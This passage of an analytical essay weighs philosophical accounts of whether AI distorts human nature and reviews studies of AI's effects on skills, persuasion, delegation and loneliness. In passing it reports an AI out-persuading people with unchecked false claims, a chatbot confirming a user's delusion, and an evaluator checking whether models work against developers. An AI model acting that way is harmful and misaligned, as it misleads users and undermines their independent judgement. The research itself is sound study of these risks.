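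The terms described in public allow evaluators to criticise but not to stop a training run or a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned in September that if findings carry little weight in decisions, the evaluations "may not amount to much". Publishing findings can still hurt a company and give evidence to someone with more power. In November California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face intrusion one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so an evaluator's report that contradicted a company's public claims could help the state bring a case. Together, an evaluator, a newspaper and an attorney general might supply all three parts of accountability, which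 none of them supplies alone.

That combination works only when someone has broken a law. At OpenAI, Apollo is investigating whether models work against their developers' intentions. An evaluator with access to training data might happen to notice that the developers' own intentions were the problem, for instance that they had trained a model to favour one candidate in an election. The evaluator might be able to publish the finding, but in many places no court or agency would have clear grounds to act on it.

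## Distortion of human nature: three accounts and their critics

A company could satisfy every evaluator, court and legislator and still sell a product that leaves its customers worse at thinking for themselves. Critics who call this a distortion of human nature need to state what has changed, which baseline they are comparing it with, and why the change is bad, but they often leave out one or two of these.

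The complaint that chatbots are ruining friendship leaves open what has changed, compared with what, and why that is bad. The change could be in how many friends people have or in how well they tolerate a friend's bad mood. The baseline could be how people lived for most of history, the same people five years earlier or, for a child, the adult she would otherwise have become. The harm could be loneliness, dependence on a company, or the loss of something worthwhile that nobody misses. A survey could settle whether people see their friends less often than they did in 2020, but not whether 2020 is the right baseline, since people had by then been using smartphones during meals together for a decade.

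Philosophers have specified the three parts differently. Some start from a nature or dignity that all humans share. Others start from autonomy, a person's capacity to form and act on their own reasons. A third group starts from capacities and relationships that people can keep only by practising them.

### Shared nature and dignity

In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama defined human nature as the behaviour and characteristics that are typical of the species and come from genes rather than environment. He was thinking mainly of genetic engineering and psychiatric drugs. He argued that everyone, whatever their wealth, sex or talent, has a quality that deserves a minimum of respect, which he called "Factor X". It is the combination of reason, language, moral choice, emotion and other traits in one creature, rather than any one of them alone. In his view,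 human rights depend on it. If engineers changed the combination in some people, there would be less reason to treat everyone as equals, and liberal democracy assumes that everyone is equal.

Fukuyama's *Natural Rights and Human History* opens with the biologist James Watson's suggestion that people should speak of human needs instead of rights. Fukuyama thinks that rights based on human nature are still the better idea, with some qualifications.

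Fukuyama makes large qualifications to his theory. Interviewed by Joseph Walker in *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, he said that Neanderthals would pose "a real problem" for it. He would protect them from suffering and from having their babies taken away, but he might not let them vote if their minds stopped developing at seven. Walker inferred that more than one set of natural rights could exist at once, and Fukuyama replied that this was exactly the problem he saw with genetic engineering. He doubts that anyone will breed a class of slaves and thinks elites are more likely to separate themselves genetically. Medieval aristocrats were taller than the poor because they ate better, and in his view the difference helped persuade people that the classes deserved different political standing.

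The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas wanted an argument that didn't need a theory of human essence. In *The Future of Human Nature*, published in English in 2003, he imagines a woman who learns that her parents chose her genes to give her, say, a talent for mathematics. Any child has to live with her parents' plans, but she can argue with them and, as an adult, reject her upbringing, whereas she can't argue with a gene. Habermas fears that the woman might no longer see herself as the sole author of her own life, and that she and her parents would no longer be equals, because they designed her and she could never answer them. He accepts genetic treatment for serious disease, since a doctor can reasonably presume that the future patient would agree to it.

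Habermas objects to a one-sided relationship, and he would object to it even if the talent for mathematics turned out to be useful. His objection is closer to Pettit's complaint about the easygoing slave owner than to Fukuyama's worry about the species.

Pope Leo XIV links the person and power more directly. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is about "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, which defended factory workers' right to a living wage and to form associations. Leo XIV told the cardinals in 2025 that he took his name partly because of that letter, and that AI now raises similar questions about dignity, justice and labour. An employer who paid starvation wages in 1891 was using his power over workers to treat them as less than persons.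 On this view, the encyclical's call to "disarm" AI and its concern for the person are part of the same argument.

Two Vatican departments had already described the Church's idea of the person in *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI from January 2025. In this view, a person is a unity of body and soul, made for relationships with other people and with God. Everyone has dignity because God created them in his own image, so no one can lose it by losing a skill. The note is therefore mostly about how people treat each other. It warns against presenting an AI system as a person, especially to children, who might learn to treat relationships as transactions. It also warns against letting a few powerful companies control the main uses of AI.

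### Autonomy

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz describes an autonomous person as part author of his own life. He argues that autonomy requires appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence.

The mental abilities are fairly modest. A person has to be able to form goals, understand what those goals require and plan accordingly. Raz explains the condition about options by describing two people whose choices are too limited for them to be autonomous. A man has fallen into a pit and will stay there for life. He has enough food, but his only choices are trivial ones about when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear. A woman lives on a small island with a fierce animal that hunts her day and night, so every choice she makes is a desperate one about survival.

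Independence means freedom from coercion and manipulation. Coercion reduces a person's options, while manipulation can leave the options unchanged but interfere with how the person comes to prefer one. Suppose a shopping assistant earns a commission on what its user buys, and its owner has tuned it to recommend purchases on evenings when the user sounds lonely. The user can still buy any product, but he is less independent.

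Raz's baseline is a threshold of ability, options and independence, rather than the nature of a species or the conditions at a particular date. A new technology does no damage to autonomy if people still have enough of all three, however strange their lives would look to their grandparents. Meeting these conditions isn't enough for an autonomous life, which Raz contrasts with drifting without ever using the capacity to choose. He adds that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something worthwhile, so extra opportunities to do evil don't add to its value.

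### Capacities and relationships that need practice

The philosopher Shannon Vallor, who works on the ethics of technology at the University of Edinburgh, wrote about "moral deskilling" in a 2015 paper. She compares moral skills with the craft skills that machinists lost when factories automated their work. Good character requires practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation calls for. People acquire it by handling many situations and noticing how things turn out. Someone who comforts a grieving friend clumsily and notices may do better next time. If machines take over these situations, people get less practice and the skill may never form. Vallor thinks it is hard to be good without this skill, though the skill alone isn't enough, since a confidence trickster also reads people well.

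Vallor objects to particular uses of AI and doesn't claim that technology always weakens people's skills. A robot that lifts patients could leave a nurse with more energy to talk to them, while a robot that talks to patients would take away the nurse's practice at doing so. Experiments are needed to test whether the uses she objects to do weaken people's skills.

*Testimony of Prof. Shannon Vallor* (2023), given to a US Senate committee, applies the idea to politics. Vallor describes self-governance as the ability to reason, think and judge for oneself how best to live, and argues that individual liberties and democracy both depend on it. In one of her examples, a student uses a chatbot to summarise a lecture he missed and then to write the exam, and his professor uses the same chatbot to write the feedback, so neither of them practises understanding the subject.

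She also told the senators that the greatest risk to our humanity comes from people who describe humane capabilities as outmoded, rather than from AI systems themselves. In her view, anyone who calls a machine "superhuman" because it outperforms people at economically valuable tasks has left conscience, love and responsibility out of what it means to be human. She worries that people who accept this view may lose confidence in those capacities and stop exercising them before any machine can replace them. That is plausible, but her evidence is mostly that earlier thinkers, including the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum in 1976, had the same fear.

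### Three test cases

Here are three invented cases. A man lets an AI assistant choose his meals, his job, his replies to his sister and his vote, and is happier and healthier for it. An eleven-year-old girl tells her secrets only to a chatbot. A healthy woman pays a surgeon to connect her brain to an AI model, so that its answers come to her like her own thoughts. Real implants are much simpler. The company Neuralink gave its first implant in 2024 to a paralysed person, who uses it to control a computer.

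| | Shared nature and dignity | Autonomy | Practised capacities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man who delegates every decision | His nature and dignity are unchanged | He has the conditions for autonomy but is drifting | Bad, because his judgement will weaken |
| Girl with a chatbot confidant | Bad in Catholic teaching; outside Fukuyama's definition | Bad if it manipulates her or limits what she can become | Bad if it replaces practice with people |
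| Woman who joins her mind to a model | A threat to equality if it creates a superior class | Acceptable if she can still reject its suggestions | Depends on which skills she goes on using |

Fukuyama distinguishes altering human nature from altering human behaviour, and the assistant alters only the man's behaviour. Any children he has will be born with the same faculties as other children. Catholics would also find it awkward to condemn someone merely for surrendering decisions, because the Church honours monks and nuns for vowing obedience to their superiors. They could reply that an abbot is a person who shares the monk's faith and must answer for him, while the assistant is a product.

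Raz would find the man's case difficult. He has normal abilities, plenty of options and, we assume, an honest assistant. He chose to delegate and could take back control tomorrow. But if he never reconsiders, the decisions that follow are hardly his own. Vallor could be firmer, since on her account his cheerfulness doesn't matter. If the assistant begins to choose badly, he may no longer be able to tell. His vote also affects other people, who depend on their fellow citizens to use some judgement. Vallor mentions Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise*, in which Americans have surrendered their voting power to a computer that supposedly knows what they want.

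Like most complaints about AI, the girl's case is far from what Fukuyama's definition covers. Her genes have not changed, so by his definition her nature is intact. Calling her situation a distortion of human nature requires a different idea of nature, such as the Catholic one, in which people exist for relationships with each other. Habermas's argument applies only partly, because she can reject the chatbot's influence when she grows up, as she could reject her parents'. But she will never have met the engineers who decided how it should respond to her.

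Raz's conditions don't fit her well either, because nobody expects an eleven-year-old to be fully autonomous. The question has to be whether she will be autonomous at 20. A chatbot that helped a shy child rehearse a difficult conversation might improve her chances, but one that its maker had tuned to keep her talking would reduce them. Vallor's account gives the clearest reason for concern. Children learn patience and how to apologise by dealing with friends who get bored, take offence and want to talk about themselves, and talking to a chatbot requires very little of either.

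The accounts divide most sharply over the woman with the implant. Fukuyama expects computers and brains to merge gradually but declined to speculate on what would follow. His argument about equality gives him reason to oppose the implant if only the rich can afford it and they then claim a right to rule. By Raz's conditions, she may well become more autonomous, since she understands more and has more options, but her independence is at risk. A person can ignore advice on a screen, but if the model's suggestions feel like her own ideas, she can't tell when its owner is influencing her. Vallor would presumably ask what the woman still works out for herself. That would probably be hard to establish, because neither she nor anyone else can see where her own thinking stops.

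### Hull: species have no fixed nature

The philosopher of biology David Hull argued in *On Human Nature* (1986) that there is probably no human nature to distort. Species evolve largely through natural selection, which works only if their members vary, so a fixed set of traits is very unlikely to characterise the human species. Biologists assign an animal to a species by its descent, so a baby who will never learn to speak is as human as her parents. Even if all humans now happened to share some traits, that would be largely an evolutionary accident, and an ethics based on those traits would rest on "historical happenstance".

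This objection damages Fukuyama's account more than any other. He anticipated part of it by defining human nature as what is typical of humans. People's heights vary but cluster around an average, and nobody is four metres tall. He thinks much of human behaviour has a similar pattern. This definition is a good answer to the claim that there is no human nature to describe, but it creates trouble for Factor X, because rights have to cover everybody and some people are far from typical. A man with a profound intellectual disability may have little language or capacity for moral choice. Fukuyama could say that the man has rights because he belongs to a species whose members usually have these traits, but then his rights come from belonging to the species and not from the traits.

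Even if human nature is happenstance, as critics charge, facts about it can still show what harms the people who exist now. The need for water is also an accident of evolution, and thirst is still bad for people. But these facts can't show that people in 500 years ought to be the same, which is closer to what Fukuyama needs to show.

Hull's argument has little effect on the other accounts. Catholic teaching bases dignity on God's creation of each person, so variation within the species doesn't affect it, but readers who don't share that belief have little reason to accept the conclusion. Habermas and Raz assume only that people can reason with each other and run their own lives. Vallor assumes only that people generally learn moral skills by practice.

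### Buchanan: human nature includes bad traits

If Hull is wrong and there is a stable human nature, it contains bad traits as well as good ones, as the American philosopher Allen Buchanan points out in *Beyond Humanity?* (2011). Humans readily favour their own group and can be cruel to outsiders. So the fact that a technology would change human nature isn't by itself an objection to it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the same point earlier in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005), which includes murder, rape, genocide, torture and racism among the things that come with our nature.

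In a 2004 magazine article on transhumanism (the movement to improve human beings through technology), Fukuyama replies that good traits and bad ones are connected. People who never felt aggression couldn't defend themselves, and people who never felt jealousy might not love. He told Walker that most governments would like obedient citizens, and that if genetic engineering made people more compliant, a society would lose its risk-takers and much of its freedom along with its troublemakers. Past regimes tried labour camps and propaganda, and Fukuyama thinks these failed in the end because human nature led people to resist.

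If he is right, human nature has been a check on unaccountable power, like the officials and soldiers who refused to support the coups in Berlin and Moscow. But this check is slow. The Soviet Union lasted almost seventy years, and its collapse came too late for the people who died in its camps.

Buchanan doubts that human traits are all so closely connected. Some connections are plausible, probably including the one between aggression and self-defence. Others have to be shown case by case, and it is hard to see how any virtue depends on people's vulnerability to dementia. Fukuyama therefore has a good reason for caution but not for a general rule. To decide which traits to protect, he has to judge which are valuable, and that requires a standard besides the fact that they are natural.

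That problem extends to any account that infers what is good directly from what is natural. It doesn't affect Raz, who never makes that inference, or Vallor, who chooses which capacities to protect because she thinks a good life and a democracy need them. Her critics can still dispute her choice.

### Bostrom's defence of posthuman dignity

Bostrom goes further than Buchanan, arguing that a *posthuman* could have dignity just as we do. By posthuman he means a being with, for example, an indefinitely long healthy life or far greater intelligence than any human alive today. He distinguishes two meanings of dignity that writers on the subject often mix: a moral status, which is everyone's right to basic respect, and a quality of excellence or nobility that people have to different degrees.

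In reply to Fukuyama's fear that recognising enhanced people would lower everyone else's status, he argues that respect isn't a fixed quantity. Western societies extended full moral status to men without property, to women and to non-white people without having to lower anyone else's. In modern societies, people of very unequal strength and intelligence also live together under the same laws.

Fukuyama reasonably answers that the groups that won equal rights had always been equal, and their opponents were wrong about the facts. People with engineered minds, however, might differ from everyone else as much as their admirers claimed. Which side is right probably depends on how large the difference is. Equal laws work across the present range of human ability, but nobody knows whether they would work across a much wider one. Fukuyama also concedes that people with severe Alzheimer's disease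 already lack some of the rights of other adults, such as the right to drive. Unequal capacities thus lead to some unequal rights, but everyone keeps a claim to basic respect.

On excellence, Bostrom argues that some people are admirable and others are base, and that the same would be true of posthumans. He denies that *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's 1932 novel about a society that manufactures contented castes, is a warning against enhancement, because its rulers deliberately stunt most people's intelligence and independence, making them less than human rather than more. He is probably right about the novel, but his argument also shows that he recognizes a kind of distortion, since he condemns that society for crippling moral and intellectual capacities, a reason close to Vallor's.

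The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom* responds to Bostrom's treatment of dignity as a quality and objects to his use of the philosopher Aurel Kolnai, who described how people experience dignity in others. It argues that Bostrom ignores passages in which Kolnai warns against the sort of posthuman world Bostrom imagines. This weakens Bostrom's claim that Kolnai supports him, but it doesn't by itself show that posthumans would lack dignity.

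Bostrom's answer to Habermas is less successful. He writes that a woman whose parents chose her genes has as much choice in life as if chance had determined them, and more if the change gave her better health or self-control. He adds that people in the 1970s wrongly predicted severe psychological damage to children conceived by IVF. The IVF comparison is useful evidence against confident predictions of misery, although those parents weren't selecting talents. But Bostrom is concerned with the woman's options, while Habermas was also asking about her relationship with the people who designed her. A defender of Habermas can accept that she has more options and still object to that relationship, because her parents, unlike chance, had intentions for her.

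Bostrom's defence supports the autonomy account more than it threatens it, because he wants individuals to decide for themselves which technologies to use. He would respond to bad choices with education and persuasion, and would normally restrict enhancement only when someone uses it to harm others. Raz would agree that choice matters, but would ask whether people chose independently.

### Writing also changed human memory

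Any theory of distortion should also explain why writing was acceptable. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, the Egyptian king Thamus tells the god who invented writing that it will make people forgetful, because they will rely on external marks instead of their own memory, and that they will seem wise without being so. The same objections could be made to chatbots today.

Thamus was partly right. In the 1930s, the American scholar Milman Parry recorded singers in Yugoslavia who composed long epics as they performed. One of them, Avdo Međedović, dictated a song of more than 12,000 lines. Albert Lord, Parry's assistant, later concluded that singers lost this ability once they began to think of a song as a fixed text to memorize. But hardly anyone now wishes writing had never spread. Bostrom includes reading and writing among the changes that might make us look "posthuman" to a hunter-gatherer, and argues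 that they haven't made us any less worthy.

The example of writing damages the account based on practice the most. Writing took away an impressive skill that people had kept up through practice, and most of them were better off, so losing a practised skill can't be bad in itself. Vallor's discussion of the printing press offers an answer. She thinks the press, which many people also feared as an agent of moral destruction, changed society for the better because it helped to produce well-informed peoples who could govern themselves. On her account, then, a technology may weaken some skills if it strengthens self-governance.

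Her defenders can also distinguish storage from judgement. A book keeps an argument available, but the reader still has to decide whether it is any good. Vallor objects that companies sell language models to speak, think and judge for us. The distinction is helpful but not sharp, because plenty of readers have let a priest or a newspaper judge for them. The benefits of printing also took centuries to become clear, so people who apply Vallor's test to a new technology have to guess.

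Fukuyama can handle the example of writing more easily, because writing didn't change anyone's genes and his definition of human nature leaves out culture altogether. But that definition also leaves out most of what people fear from chatbots.

### Changes that people come to welcome

If a chatbot makes a woman lonely or confused, she can complain, and nearly everyone will agree that something has gone wrong. If she comes to like how it has changed her, the change may have been good, or it may have altered the standard by which she judges it. Her approval can't show which, because people can approve of either kind of change. Literate people are glad they learned to read, and the lower castes in *Brave New World* are also glad to be lower castes.

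Leon Kass, who chaired President George W. Bush's bioethics council, predicted that humans who mastered their own nature would end up like "a contented cow". Bostrom rightly calls this prediction unsupported, but the image is still a useful description of the problem, because people changed in this way would be content and so would not report that anything was wrong.

Asking people beforehand whether they want a change isn't reliable either. A man may dread becoming a father and, a year later, be unable to imagine wanting any other life. If such changes required people's prior approval, people would rarely become anything they didn't already understand.

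Raz's condition of independence suggests looking at how the approval came about. If a company has trained its companion to praise users for relying on it, their satisfaction is poor evidence. But many changes happen without manipulation. Millions of people may stop making decisions because the assistant is convenient, and each may have chosen freely at every step.

A better test, which fits Vallor's account, is whether people can still criticise what has happened to them. Literate people can, as Plato did when he criticised writing in writing, but the castes in Huxley's novel mostly can't. The man who delegates all his decisions may fail the test, because he might ask his assistant to judge even whether he relies on it too much. The test assumes that the ability to question one's own life is worth keeping, and a contented person may disagree. An appeal to human nature avoids this problem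 because it doesn't depend on what anyone prefers, but Hull and Buchanan have given reasons to doubt that standard.

Doctors have faced a small version of the problem. In 2004, a Dutch team described a 62-year-old man with severe Parkinson's disease whose brain implant allowed him to move but made him manic. With the stimulation off, he was bedridden but mentally competent. The doctors let him decide in that state, and he chose to live with the stimulation on, in a psychiatric hospital. They could consult him free of the implant's effects because they could switch it off, but a person who has confided in a chatbot since early childhood has no earlier self to consult. The adults who decide for her have mainly their own upbringing as a baseline.

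## Evidence that AI use changes skills, judgement and relationships

The Dutch doctors could switch off their patient's implant and see what he was like without it. Researchers can do something similar with AI by testing people before they start using it and again after they lose access, but few studies do this. Most test people during use or a few minutes afterwards, when a temporary habit looks the same as a lasting change.

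### Doctors who used AI to find polyps

Some of the best before-and-after evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths called polyps in the bowel. AI software can mark suspected polyps on the screen. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The researchers counted only colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before the centres introduced the software and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of the 795 earlier procedures and 22.4 per cent of the 648 later ones.

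The drop is serious because patients are more likely to develop bowel cancer later if their doctors find fewer adenomas. But the study wasn't randomised, and the season or the mix of patients may have changed between the two periods.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) measured how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres before, during and after using AI. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI and was 36.3 per cent after the clinics removed it. After adjustment for differences between patients, the first and last rates were practically the same. The six experienced doctors stayed between 26.7 and 28.3 per cent throughout. The AI helped the less experienced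 doctors while they had it, and neither group clearly gained or lost skill afterwards.

The Norwegian results are consistent with a fall of up to about a quarter in the experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp, compared with the Polish fall of about 31 per cent. A lasting loss as large as the Polish one therefore looks unlikely among these doctors, though a smaller loss is possible and the two teams counted different kinds of polyp. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few procedures in the last phase, one of them only 14.

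Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Doctors who expect a box to appear around each polyp may search the screen less, then search more once they know no box will appear. This explanation is plausible, but a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues found no decline in unassisted detection after the software was introduced. However, the doctors also gained experience during that time, which could have hidden a loss.

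These findings bear on the practice-based account of distortion only by analogy, because spotting polyps is closer to the machinists' craft in Vallor's comparison than to the moral skills she worries about. Losing the ability to spot them also isn't a loss of autonomy. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. They have lost a skill, but they can still see the world accurately and act on what they value.

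### Learning with AI

Beginners who rely on AI may never acquire the skills that experts risk losing. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students to practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, a version that gave hints instead of answers, or no AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice grades by 48 per cent, but when the students who had used it took an exam without it, they scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI. The version with hints raised practice grades even more and largely avoided the harm, but didn't clearly improve exam results.

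In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar code library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a quiz straight afterwards, against 67 per cent for those without, and weren't significantly faster. Those who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do better than those who had it write the code, but they chose how to use it, so they may have done better because they were keener to learn.

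Some results are favourable. *AI Cosmos* (2026) describes a preregistered trial (one whose plan the researchers published in advance) in which 54 people learned to code with an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot set up to teach, or a system that also let them run and debug their code. Neither the teaching chatbot nor the full system gave complete solutions. Learners with the full system improved most, whether their starting scores were high or low. But the trial had no group without AI, and the researchers were testing their own system, so it's better evidence about how to design an AI tutor than about whether people need one.

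These findings fit Vallor's view that how AI is used matters more than the technology itself. Students seem to learn less when the AI does the part they were supposed to practise. But a bad exam result after a few lessons is much less serious than a damaged mind, because a student who has learned little algebra can usually still learn it next term.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments, with 6,923 people, that tested whether AI can change people's opinions better than skilled humans can. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of partner they had. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A comparison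 group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Change in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Issues supplied a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
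| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, including practice against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters lost even though they chose the issues and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI's main advantage seems to have been volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

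Those claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people who had heard more false claims were hardly any more likely to think their partner had lied. False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. That is worrying, but it is probably an old human weakness that AI can exploit more fully because it writes quickly.

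In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by about 7 pence per person, and the AI increased them by about 21 pence.

Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations about policy. Among the 2,782 people who answered the policy questions again, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. People who had discussed the charity received a new bonus about four and a half months later, and neither kind of persuader had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave. The researchers hadn't preregistered this follow-up. It suggests that a single conversation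 has a small lasting effect, but people talk to chatbots repeatedly, and nobody has tested whether the effects accumulate.

The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers. Someone people already know and trust might persuade them more than a debating champion would, and many people would never spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a machine.

The results bear mainly on Raz's condition of independence. Changing someone's mind with a good argument doesn't violate it, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a persuader who supplies a lot of information could leave citizens better informed. Persuading someone with many claims they can't check is harder to defend. But the experiments measured people's opinions, so they can't show whether people became worse at forming them.

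### People who hand over their decisions

Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, replace users' own value judgements, or lead users to act against their values. Another Claude model read and rated the conversations to protect privacy.

About one conversation in 1,300 could have seriously distorted someone's beliefs, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion about government surveillance. Severe cases of users handing over their moral judgements or their decisions were rarer, though each kind occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Around 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate problem of some kind, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

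Some users asked over 50 to 100 exchanges for word-for-word romantic messages and advice on when to send them, and seem to have sent the messages with few changes. A few returned to express regret, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent of conversations and had adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent. They regard both as minimum figures, since users who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. They found no clear case of a user ending up with a value judgement that wasn't really their own. That outcome matters most to the autonomy account and is also the hardest to see in a transcript.

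The percentages are rough. When the researchers checked the ratings against human ones, more than 95 per cent were within one level on a four-level scale, so many moderate cases could have been rated severe. Severe cases were also so rare that wrongly flagging one conversation in a thousand would produce more of them than the study found. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, although the results they published are not flattering to it.

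The evidence also lacks a comparison with what people did before they used AI. Someone who asks Claude whether her boyfriend is a narcissist might otherwise have asked her sister, who can be just as certain with as little information. But the sister knows the boyfriend and will still be around if the advice turns out badly.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with at least a moderate problem. This is an example of the difficulty with changes that people welcome, and companies have often trained models on such ratings. Problem conversations also became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why. The models may have changed, or different people may have started sending feedback.

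The study is directly relevant to the case of the man who delegates everything, but it looks at conversations one at a time. It therefore can't distinguish a man who asks for one script and may just be having a bad evening from one who asks every day and may be giving up part of his life. To tell them apart, researchers would have to follow the same people for months and then test how well they decide without help, as Pedersen and colleagues did with doctors.

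The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the research by an international group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, concludes that AI use "may affect people's ability to make informed choices and act on them". It makes a stronger claim about jobs, that AI "will likely" automate a wide range of mental work. The review came out in February, before the Norwegian study and the persuasion experiments. "May" still seems about right, because the newer work strengthens the evidence for short-term influence but doesn't show that people lose the ability to choose.

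### Chatbots, attachment and loneliness

Findings on whether chatbots make people lonelier depend a great deal on what a study compares chatbots with. The best-known trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), compared them only with other chatbots. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

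On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely and slightly less sociable. Everyone used a chatbot, so the holidays or the time of year could have caused either change. The randomised groups differed very little. For example, people who spoke with the chatbot scored 0.03 or 0.04 points lower on a four-point loneliness scale than people who typed. Personal conversations made people very slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than conversations on topics they chose themselves.

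More alarmingly, people who spent longer with ChatGPT each day finished the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it. However, participants chose how long to talk. The researchers adjusted for loneliness at the start, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might well have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more. The finding therefore can't show that heavy use harmed people, though it is a good reason to study heavy users.

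No one seems to have repeated this trial exactly. The nearest thing to a follow-up is a larger and better designed study by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. It randomised how strongly a model's replies encouraged friendship with the user. They adjusted an open-weight model internally to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very warm, and 2,028 British adults talked to one of them every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 had a single conversation.

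At first, the warm versions scored 11 points higher out of 100 for engagement than the cold ones, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. The gap in attachment grew instead. People with warm models felt sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points, and were keener to seek AI companionship in future. Moderately warm versions had the strongest effects, and the typical model released in 2025 was nearly that warm. After a month, warmth had no detectable effect on loneliness, social connection, anxiety, depression or general wellbeing. People who discussed their feelings had very slightly worse emotional health at the end than people who discussed politics.

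Kirk and colleagues found that 23 per cent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern familiar from addiction. But a warm model produced only about one extra case for every 23 people, so most of those cases would probably have occurred with a cold model too. The researchers devised the category themselves, and it isn't a diagnosis.

Studies that compare chatbots with something else give less dramatic results:

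- *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks of daily chats with a companion chatbot to three weeks of word games. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Its users did report a stronger desire to connect with others after one and two weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises what appears to be the same trial, with 183 participants, and adds that four weeks after it ended the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.
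- Researchers at the University of British Columbia assigned 296 first-semester students to text another new student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* puts the reduction at around 9 per cent. The chatbot did no better than the journal.
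- In a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, the half who received an AI care robot improved on isolation, loneliness and depression relative to the others. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* reports it alongside other robot studies with no significant benefit.

The care robot and the student chatbot may both have had the effects the researchers measured. A chatbot could be a reasonable help to a widow who sees nobody all day, because she has little company for it to displace. It could still be a poor use of an evening for a new student, who is surrounded by people who would also like a friend.

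A few weeks of moderate use, then, seems to have little effect on adults' loneliness. This is compatible with *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of this research, which finds that some groups of users show dependency or withdraw from people, but that nobody has yet measured how often chatbots cause either across a population. The review finds stronger evidence that chatbots delivering a structured therapy can reduce symptoms in the short term.

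The evidence on attachment is most relevant to Raz, because a company could use these methods to make people want a product that does nothing for them. The study of students gives some support to Vallor and to the Catholic view that people need each other, since a stranger reduced students' loneliness when an ideally supportive machine didn't. But Vallor is worried about the capacity for friendship, which can decline even as a person feels less lonely. These trials relied mainly on what users reported about themselves and included no reports from their friends.

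### Effects over years and on children

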